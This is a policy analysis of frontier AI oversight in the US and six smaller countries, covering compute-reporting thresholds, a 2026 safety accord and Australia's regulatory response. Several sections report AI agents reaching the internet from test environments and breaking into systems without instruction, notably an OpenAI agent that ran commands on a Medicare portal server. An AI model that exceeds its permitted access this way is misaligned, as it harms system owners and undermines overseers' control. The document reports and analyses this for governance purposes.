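On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The companies agreed to four layers of control over frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

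- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all the others and makes sure that the company deals with problems

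This is more ambitious than a short test before release, because it covers training as well as deployment, and biological and chemical threats as well as cyberattacks. The companies also committed to ensuring that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

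None of the four layers requires a government tester, however. If an outside auditor finds a serious fault, the report goes to a committee of the company's own board. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. Companies were already doing some of what they promised. OpenAI's board, for example, had set up a safety committee in 2024.

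The signatories disagreed about how much they had settled. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text is consistent with Amodei's view, since it allows that laws or regulations might eventually make the measures compulsory. We can't tell from the text whether Trump obtained anything the companies would have refused without him.

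On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The administration renamed CAISI again that autumn. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies have followed the order unevenly and that some still used "AI" in December. These changes in wording do not alter what CAISI can require of a company.

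The "Super Intelligence Force", a White House task force that Trump announced on 4 October, may matter more. The Washington Examiner reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. According to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*, critics said that the new body "isn't the answer". A task force can bring together powers that agencies already hold, such as export controls and government contracts, which may help a president who wants to press a company. But it would need an act of Congress to gain new powers over developers. Clayton's appointment also continued the shift of AI policy from a standards agency towards the intelligence services.

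### Why cyber capability drove the change

Trump still did not support regulating frontier risk in general. The June order opens with praise for the removal of "bureaucratic constraints" on developers, and section 3 mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of control. Most of the rest concerns defence against hackers. Officials were to strengthen military and civilian networks, set up a clearinghouse to find and patch software flaws, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools.

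Axios places the August framework in the context of high-profile cyberattacks and rapid advances by Chinese developers, and AI Now reports that lawmakers were pressing technology companies about security. Cyberattacks and Chinese advances were easier to show to a sceptical president than hypothetical dangers such as a pandemic or a rogue AI.

Cyber capability also gives officials a self-interested reason to want early access to models, even if they have no wish to regulate anyone. If a new model can find an unknown flaw in the software that runs a power station, the operator can use it to fix the flaw before attackers get the chance to exploit it. Early access to a model that can help to design a pathogen is much less useful to defenders, since a month's warning is rarely enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. The trusted-partner scheme is therefore a good way to deal with cyber threats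 but does little about biological ones.

This bargain was also easier for companies to accept because, under the order, they were asked to help protect American infrastructure but not to prove that their models were safe.

The order's narrow focus on cyber capabilities leaves gaps. A model that is exceptional at biology but mediocre at hacking could fall below the NSA's threshold and miss the 30-day review, although CAISI might still test it under its own agreement with the developer. The benchmark is also poorly suited to loss of control. The tests would measure whether a model can break into a computer system, but the incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed also raised the question of whether a model will do so without being asked.

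## Compute reporting from 2023 to 2026

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required frontier developers to tell the US government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, almost fifteen months after it was signed and before the Commerce Department had made the requirement a permanent regulation.

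### Why regulators count operations

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, through an enormous amount of arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed, regardless of speed, so a slow computer can reach the same figure as a fast one by running longer.

Officials who want early warning of a dangerous model can ask how much computation the developer plans to use, even before there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that companies work this out in advance because large training runs are expensive. A cloud provider can also check the figure without seeing the model's design or data.

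Compute is a useful trigger for reporting because it roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts unseen data. Better prediction tends to bring better performance on practical tasks. A developer can't easily avoid the trigger by using less compute, since with the same methods it would get a weaker model.

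The threshold also leaves out small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million at a rather optimistic rental price for chips, and 10^25 about $7 million. Few university laboratories or start-ups could exceed 10^26 operations by accident.

But compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is. It predicts capability imperfectly, and the risk from a given capability also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore recommended using compute only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, and test results would determine which safeguards they needed.

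### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), usually called Executive Order 14110, gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, three thresholds applied:

- 10^26 operations for models in general
- 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
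- a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster in a single data centre with very fast internal connections

Developers had to report any training under way or planned, who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from thieves. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what they did in response. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, the order required any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence people or events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

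A company that owned a large enough cluster had to report the cluster's location and total computing power, even if the company trained no models. The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models on their machines.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. A critical paper from the Mercatus Center noted that the act dates from the Cold War, but that much broader worries, such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses, had driven the order. Still, section 4.2 dealt mostly with security, and asking companies for information is an ordinary use of the act. Biden did not try to use the act to block a model's release, which would have been a much bigger legal step.

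### A calculation near the threshold

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token (a word or part of a word). Training one takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

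Suppose a company trains a dense model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

This is 10% below the general threshold, so the company would not have to report the model. If it used 34 trillion tokens instead, the total would be 1.02 × 10^26 and the company would have to report the model, although the two models would probably be about equally capable.

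Whether a model crosses the threshold can also depend on what counts as training. After the main run, developers fine-tune a model, for example to make it follow instructions. Heim and Koessler found that this usually added about 1% to the compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model. An extra 14% would take the first model to about 1.03 × 10^26, just over the threshold. They preferred to count only the main run, because many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning done before release.

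The cluster threshold fits the model threshold fairly well. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum. If a cluster rated at 10^20 operations per second achieves 40% of that, or 4 × 10^19, it would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster half that size would fall below the cluster threshold and could train the same model in 58 days, but the developer would still have to report the model.

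Such a cluster was very large for its time. Nvidia's A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, so a company would have needed about 320,000 of them to reach the threshold.

### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department began with a mandatory survey. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent the questions on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning advanced AI models, according to the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told Reuters that companies would have 30 days to answer and that any company unwilling to comply was "a red flag for me" (Shepardson, 2024).

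Officials were less clear about what they would do with the answers. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said in an interview that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", according to Carrier Management (2024). But section 4.2 gave nobody the power to block the release of an unsafe system. When Raimondo spoke about the survey at Stanford University, she did not say what action might follow a worrying report, according to *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024).

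In September 2024, the bureau proposed that companies email the government every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. A company that had reported something would have to keep responding every quarter until it had confirmed seven times in a row that it had nothing new to add.

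The proposal kept the general threshold but changed two others. It dropped the condition that a cluster be in a single data centre, which would have made it harder to avoid reporting by spreading machines across several buildings. It also raised the network speed at which machines counted as one cluster. Biological models would be covered by a separate survey.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced, and that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year answering the survey. That is a tiny burden for companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on a single training run. But the bureau also said that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Biden's officials had set it for the next generation of models.

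The penalties were light too. Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports*, a legal analysis of the proposal, cast doubt on its power to compel compliance. The maximum penalty for wilfully ignoring a survey was a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, though its executives might well worry about prison.

The Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a response to the consultation, asked for a stronger rule, with a register of large collections of advanced chips and a confidential channel through which AI workers could report dangers. Both would have helped officials check what companies told them, since the proposed rule relied mainly on developers to report their own plans and test results honestly.

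Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. In *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, the law firm Hinckley Allen expected a final rule within months. But Commerce had not issued one when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the rule. The online record of the Bureau of Industry and Security's notice lists it only as a proposed rule. The power to demand reports came from the Defense Production Act, so a later president could revive the reporting requirement as long as Congress kept the act in force.

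### What companies reported

The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) says developers notified the department of red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters. It does not name any company, give the number of reports, or describe anything the department did in response.

Officials may have used the reports in ways they did not disclose. A report could have prompted a private phone call, or helped the US AI Safety Institute choose which models to test. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such reports unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. But Commerce could have described their use in general terms without naming anyone, and in that statement, which celebrated its achievements, it cited only the collection of information.

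The duty was also short-lived. Heim and Koessler wrote that no model had officially been reported above 10^26 operations by July 2024. Compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and a congressional report had put the threshold slightly above the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. So Trump probably ended the duty around when it would have begun to cover finished models regularly.

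The order clearly gave officials leverage over information, because they could require a company to disclose facts it preferred to keep private. Neither the British memoranda nor CAISI's agreements allow this. There is no public evidence that any company refused to comply, or that any disclosed something it would otherwise have hidden.

The order may have influenced companies indirectly. It did not require red-team tests, but Heim and Koessler argued that having to report the results would push companies to run them, since a blank answer would look irresponsible. This is plausible for a careless newcomer, but it matters less for the leading developers, some of which, including OpenAI, already ran such tests.

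### Does compute still track danger?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes AI researcher Sara Hooker, who called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One reason they might fail is that developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

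Even at the lowest estimate, a threshold would quickly become outdated. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, well below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. The highest estimate is hard to believe over three years, because it implies that by October 2026 a single A100 running at its maximum speed could have trained an equally capable model in about 17 days. Nobody has shown anything close.

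How much this matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. If officials want early warning of new dangers, they mainly need to watch the largest training runs, where new abilities are most likely to appear first. A high threshold can do that even as older abilities take less compute to reproduce. If officials instead want to know about every model that could help to make a biological weapon, a fixed threshold will fail within a few years. Lowering the threshold helps for a while but covers more and more small developers. *The Closing Window* warns that the whole approach would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

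Biden's order told Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, but it is not obvious whether to raise or lower them. Heim and Koessler saw reasons to lower a threshold as training became more efficient, but also to raise it if models above it turned out to be harmless or if cheaper chips made it cover too many small companies.

Another objection is that a model can become more capable after training if it spends more computation on each answer, either by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and picking the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that works for longer. The thresholds in the American order and the EU's AI Act do not count the computation spent on answers.

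Ansari's numbers are illustrative, not measured. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and they thought such improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. But they wrote in 2024, before developers relied so heavily on models that reason at length. Even a factor of 20 would make a model trained with 10^25 operations more capable than an unimproved one at the American threshold. Heim and Koessler suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower from the start, as a safety margin.

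Monitoring how people use models would address this more directly but would be harder to enforce. Ansari examined 20 methods for monitoring or controlling models in use and found that 15 already had some commercial technology to support them. The methods work best when the company running the model cooperates, and none was adequate against a government determined to evade them. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy far more than counting the operations in a training run.

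Distillation is a third way around the threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one and gets much of the larger model's ability with far less compute. If one company builds both, it would have had to report the large model, so the gap is less serious than when someone else, perhaps abroad, makes the copy. In that case, officials would know about the original but not who had reproduced its abilities or whether the copy had kept any safeguards.

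These objections all concern models that the threshold misses, but officials could also do little about the models it covered. Section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to stop a company from releasing a model, even if the company had reported that the model could help a novice make a pathogen. Officials would have had to persuade the company, find another law or ask Congress for a new one.

Even so, the reports could have been valuable, because officials can't ask to test a model they have never heard of. Six months' notice would also have given them time to prepare. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, thought the duty proportionate for a similar reason, saying it seemed reasonable for the government to be aware of what AI companies were doing. But this argument supports reporting as the first stage of a larger system, and the United States had not built the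 later stages.

### From compute to measured capability

The order that Trump signed in June 2026 uses a classified test of cyber capability instead of a compute threshold, which avoids several of the problems above. Small, efficient models and distilled models can score highly on the test, and testers can give a model plenty of time to reason. But testers will underestimate a model unless they work hard to bring out its full abilities.

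Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, so they give less warning than a training plan. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted governments to first use compute to find the models that deserve attention, then use capability tests to decide what to do about them. The Trump administration adopted something like the second step without the first. Because its scheme is also voluntary, officials have no general right to learn that a company is training a powerful model, and they may not know which companies have chosen not to take part.

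Biden's order also covered risks that the June order leaves out. It defined the models of concern partly by whether they could help people make biological weapons or could evade human control through deception.

Lawyers and analysts disagreed about whether the June order went further than Biden's. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* describes it as broader and farther-reaching, even though it is technically voluntary. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says it is unlikely to change how developers deal with the government, because most of them already had testing agreements with CAISI.

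Crowell & Moring has a point, since officials learn much more from examining a model than from reading a company's summary of its own tests. But they can examine a model only if the company agrees. Biden's order obtained less information from each developer but applied to every American developer above the compute threshold, so it was more demanding for those that did not want government attention.

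### The thresholds that remain

No federal duty to report training compute is now in force in the United States. One federal compute threshold may still formally exist, in an export rule that the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that this rule, too, used training compute to decide which models it covered.

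In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The formal repeal took longer. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the department withdrew a final rule from White House review, apparently the one meant to rescind parts of the diffusion rule.

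Compute thresholds have lasted better outside the federal government. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California and New York use 10^26 in their frontier AI laws. South Korea, which otherwise puts innovation first, also has a compute threshold.

Britain never put a compute threshold into law. Its 2023 white paper raised the idea of a duty to report large models, but ministers did not pursue it. Ansari lists a British code of practice with "comparable benchmarks" among existing threshold regimes, but gives no number and notes that the code has no basis in statute. Japan, Singapore and India have not legislated a threshold either. In these countries, a developer can begin a training run of any size without telling the government.

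## Six other countries that put innovation first

Japan, Singapore, India, Canada, South Korea and Australia all want AI investment, and none of them is home to a frontier developer. Their officials therefore deal mostly with foreign companies, which train their models abroad and could withhold them from a small market if its rules became too costly. South Korea has nevertheless placed binding safety duties on the largest models. Australia had decided against new AI legislation but changed course after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. It now plans a regulator that can penalise developers.

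### Japan, Singapore and India

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and requires companies to cooperate with government policy on AI, but it sets no penalty for those that don't. If AI harms people's rights, officials can investigate and then offer guidance. Companies have long complied with informal requests from Japanese ministries because they expect to need the same officials' goodwill later, but an American developer with a small office in Tokyo has less to lose by refusing.

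Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside a government technology agency. It writes guidance on testing but cannot require developers to hand over a model. The memorandum of cooperation it signed with Anthropic in October 2025 is, like the British memoranda, mainly a statement of intent.

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and added versions for generative AI in 2024 and for AI agents in January 2026. All are voluntary. The government has focused on making tests cheap and easy to run, with a public toolkit called AI Verify and, since October 2023, a "sandbox" in which companies and testers try out evaluation methods together. Its safety institute is a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, with no regulatory powers.

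In late 2024 Singapore's media and technology regulator had people from nine Asian countries probe several language models, including Anthropic's Claude, for cultural bias. Developers have good reason to welcome such work, since their own testers know little about many Asian languages and customs. A small country can get a company's cooperation by offering expertise the company lacks. This is harder with bioweapons or hacking, where American and British testers have more money and access to secrets.

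In March 2024 India's technology ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested models to Indian users, but it dropped the requirement within two weeks after start-ups and investors objected. The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 take a lighter approach. They include "innovation over restraint" among their seven principles and saw no need for a separate AI law at that point. But they recommended a national database of AI incidents and gave a role to the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government had announced in January 2025 as a network of universities and other research bodies.

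India has more to bargain with than Singapore. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called it the company's second-largest market. But the 2024 episode suggests that Indian start-ups would resist any condition broad enough to apply to them too.

### Canada

Canada came closest to passing a law that would let the government stop an AI system. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have let a minister order a company to stop offering a "high-impact" system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm, and the worst offences would have carried fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue. Ministers later proposed amendments to cover general-purpose models. Critics objected that the bill left its most important terms to later regulations. It was still in committee when it lapsed in January 2025, because Justin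 Trudeau, then prime minister, ended the parliamentary session.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, launched two months earlier with C$50 million over five years, survived, as did a 2023 voluntary code for generative AI. The institute funds research and takes part in international tests. The government had planned it alongside a law that would have let ministers act on a dangerous finding. Without that law, the institute's researchers can warn about a model, but ministers have no special power to act on the warning.

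Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said early on that he wanted to put less emphasis on regulation. That August the government signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models, but the agreement covered the use of AI in public services.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it supports the AI industry, but it also imposes duties on developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in the country whom officials can hold to account. Korean officials can therefore require information that British and Japanese officials can only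 request.

However, the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. A developer that neglects its safety duties would first receive an order to fix the problem, and would risk a fine only if it disobeyed. A frontier developer probably cares far more about avoiding embarrassment and selling to Korean companies than about the fine.

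The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute. It studies and tests models but leaves enforcement to the ministry. The ministry has also had a memorandum with OpenAI since October 2025 about building data centres outside the Seoul region, so the officials who would enforce the Act against OpenAI are also seeking its investment.

### Australia before the breach

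In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping, for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. It dropped them in its National AI Plan of December 2025 and relied instead on existing law and a new AI Safety Institute. The institute received A$29.9 million (about £15 million), less than a sixth of the UK institute's initial budget.

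The plan's chapter *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists reviews of how the law deals with AI in copyright, health care and medical devices. This is ordinary light-touch regulation. Ministers confirmed the policy in April 2026, writing in the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* that "established laws remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks".

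Officials were already worried about what frontier models could do to computer security. According to Devdiscourse's *Australia Joins Forces with Anthropic to Tackle Cybersecurity Challenges*, the government began working with Anthropic after a preview of the company's Mythos model found thousands of serious flaws in all the major operating systems and web browsers. But iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the Department of Home Affairs advised agencies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should first fix basic weaknesses they had long neglected.

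### The breach of the Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password.

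The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept its access. Nobody had told it to attack anything, so the incident is a mild example of the loss of control that safety institutes worry about.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

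| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident, after a review of "billions" of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email in a daily check | 84 |
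| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in the Australian government. It then wrote to an address meant for members of the public who spot security flaws, and described a "security vulnerability". A junior analyst could easily have taken this for a routine tip.

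The Australian government itself caused another nine days of delay. The institute it had created to understand advanced AI was among the last to hear of the warning, because it went first to a security team that was checking for a software flaw.

Tests before release would probably not have prevented any of this, since the agent was running inside OpenAI during training and evaluation. The abandoned guardrails might not have helped much either, because they dealt mainly with AI systems that people in Australia would use, and the agent was not a product. But a duty to report incidents promptly would have applied while OpenAI knew about the incident and the government did not.

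The 54 days before that are a harder problem. OpenAI discovered the breach only because it went back through an enormous number of old runs. A company that never looked would have had nothing to report and broken no reporting rule. So a reporting duty works properly only alongside a duty to monitor, and regulators would have to check that companies were monitoring.

### From complaint to proposed law

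Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman about the slow disclosure and described the breach in a speech to the United Nations. Three other government systems might also have been affected. By 25 September the government was considering mandatory reporting of security breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

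Three days later OpenAI apologised. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have responded better. In October its executives told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

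Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, also told the inquiry that the company had added monitoring that let staff stop training if a model used the internet in a way it shouldn't. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that Kwon supported mandatory reporting of similar incidents in Australia.

The new monitoring changes how a frontier developer works, but it is weak evidence of Australian leverage. OpenAI needed to stop its agents from breaking into other people's systems regardless of what the Australian government thought. It was already dealing with an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed comparable incidents outside Australia. Australian pressure more plausibly explains the apology, but apologizing required much less of OpenAI than the monitoring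 did.

The inquiry's members, from both main parties, wrote to Albanese on 12 October with early advice. They wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Burnham raised the same idea in Britain seven weeks later. The members also wanted Australia to let companies train new models there only if its security agencies could see the models early.

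*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, a separate review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government's procedures were suited to attacks by malicious hackers rather than an incident of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the breach was anything new, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy. The review recommended closer links with developers, including staff exchanges, and asked the government to consider compulsory safety reports with fixed deadlines.

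On 10 November, ministers accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and went further, announcing a dedicated AI safety regulator and legal duties for frontier developers. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on a company that breached its safety and security obligations, refused independent checks of its models or failed to report cyber incidents to the government rapidly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, developers would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

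The rules would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia and would cover all stages of a model's development and deployment, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A rule about products would not have covered the Medicare agent, which was never on sale, but the Australian plan would make good conduct during training overseas a condition of doing business in the country. The plan as ABC News describes it does not include a power to hold back a model.

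The European Union, California, New York and South Korea had already legislated when Albanese called Australia "the first mover in this space". His government had not yet set the size of the penalties and expected to introduce its bill in 2027.

It is unclear whether OpenAI broke Australian law. Some Australian experts wanted a prosecution, but hacking offences usually depend on a person's intent, and here no person intended to break in. The review therefore suggested considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop harmful behaviour by models they develop.

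Such an offence would give companies a strong reason to be careful. It could also make them more reluctant to search old records for breaches or report what they found, unless prompt disclosure counted in their favour. Australia learned about the Medicare breach only because OpenAI looked for it and voluntarily reported it, though late.

The institute will also need people who can examine a frontier model. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find them. Developers have little reason to worry about a penalty for refusing a test if the institute is not ready to run one. The parliamentary inquiry published its final report later in November. Technology executives quoted in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* called the report a solid start, provided that its recommendations led to action.

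### The international network of institutes

Governments that cannot each build a large testing body can share the work. In November 2024, ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India was not among the founders. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had already done, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

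The members run joint tests to check whether different teams get the same result from the same model. Small differences in how testers phrase a question, or in how many attempts they give a model, can change its score substantially, and a developer could use such differences to dismiss a worrying result. The members tested AI agents together in 2025, and in February 2026 they published points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations.

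For the network's first joint exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta had already released, so they did not need access to an unreleased model. The network has no power to demand anything from a company, so each member has only the rights that its own laws and agreements provide.

A member with early access could in principle warn the others about a dangerous model, but only if its government thinks allies should know and its contracts with the developer allow it. Those contracts often protect commercial secrets. A country without its own agreement would then depend on a larger ally's willingness to share.

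### How 24 countries compare

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) compares how well 24 countries, including all six discussed here, had prepared for frontier AI risks. The report comes from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, with contributions from Chinese technology companies and from researchers in several countries.

The researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions, which they grouped into 22 indicators across six areas, such as institutions, technical evaluation and incident response. For each indicator they placed a country in one of five tiers, from S at the top through A, B and C to D. They did not add up points. Each tier has its own conditions, and a country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets. For example, these are the tiers for control over deployment:

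- **S:** the country requires approval or filing for high-risk or frontier systems, requires measures to reduce risk, has a way to suspend or withdraw a system, and has actually intervened since 2024; its companies or other bodies also publish how they control access
- **A:** the country has a way to suspend or withdraw a system and has used it, together with either an approval requirement or both required safeguards and published safety tests
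- **B:** the country requires approval or safeguards, and there is some published evidence of controls, tests or intervention
- **C:** at least one basic control exists
- **D:** the country does not meet the conditions for C

Qiao and colleagues treated the top two tiers, S and A, as signs of "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds of the countries reached these tiers for setting standards, but fewer than 40% did for red-teaming and safety audits, about a quarter for incident reporting, and only about a fifth for deployment control. More than half reached them for taking part in international bodies, but fewer than 30% did for sharing information about risks across borders or holding joint exercises.

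Wealthier countries were better prepared overall. Five of the six countries discussed here are in the high-income group of 13. India is grouped with only Egypt and Ethiopia, so the group's average reveals little about India. The researchers gave no overall scores and warned against treating the results as a ranking.

The tiers are a poor guide to leverage over developers, partly because some are easy to reach. On the indicator for laws, a country can reach tier B with an act that promotes AI but imposes no obligations. If a regulator there has also investigated one AI product, perhaps over personal data, the country moves up to A even if it has placed no duty on a frontier developer. Pending bills also count, so Canada's failed act would have received a B while it was before parliament.

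The questions also cover only whether a country has a safety institute, not how many people work there or which models they have seen. Published tests by universities and companies can count towards a country's red-teaming tier, even if officials had no part in them. No question covers whether a frontier developer gave the government an unreleased model, or changed one because of what testers found.

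Qiao and colleagues relied on public information, so private agreements and confidential tests may be missing too. They acknowledged that finding no evidence of an arrangement did not prove a country lacked one. Their evidence also stops at 31 August 2026, ten days before OpenAI's email to Services Australia, so the comparison describes Australia when it still relied on existing law.

### What smaller countries can bargain with

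Australia's plan depends on access to customers, the most obvious source of leverage. But Australia has only about 28 million people, and a frontier developer can earn most of its money elsewhere. If a rule would delay a worldwide launch by two months, the company might launch later in Australia, or not at all. Leaving the country would cost far more, however, than complying with a rule that required only prompt incident reports. OpenAI's support for mandatory reporting fits this pattern.

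A small country's rule is also easier to follow when a larger market already has a similar one. A developer that has written a safety framework for European or Californian regulators can send the same document to Australia or South Korea. Small countries are therefore better at enforcing requirements that others share than at inventing stricter ones. They may still help, because a company has a harder time keeping quiet about an incident when another regulator is also asking about it.

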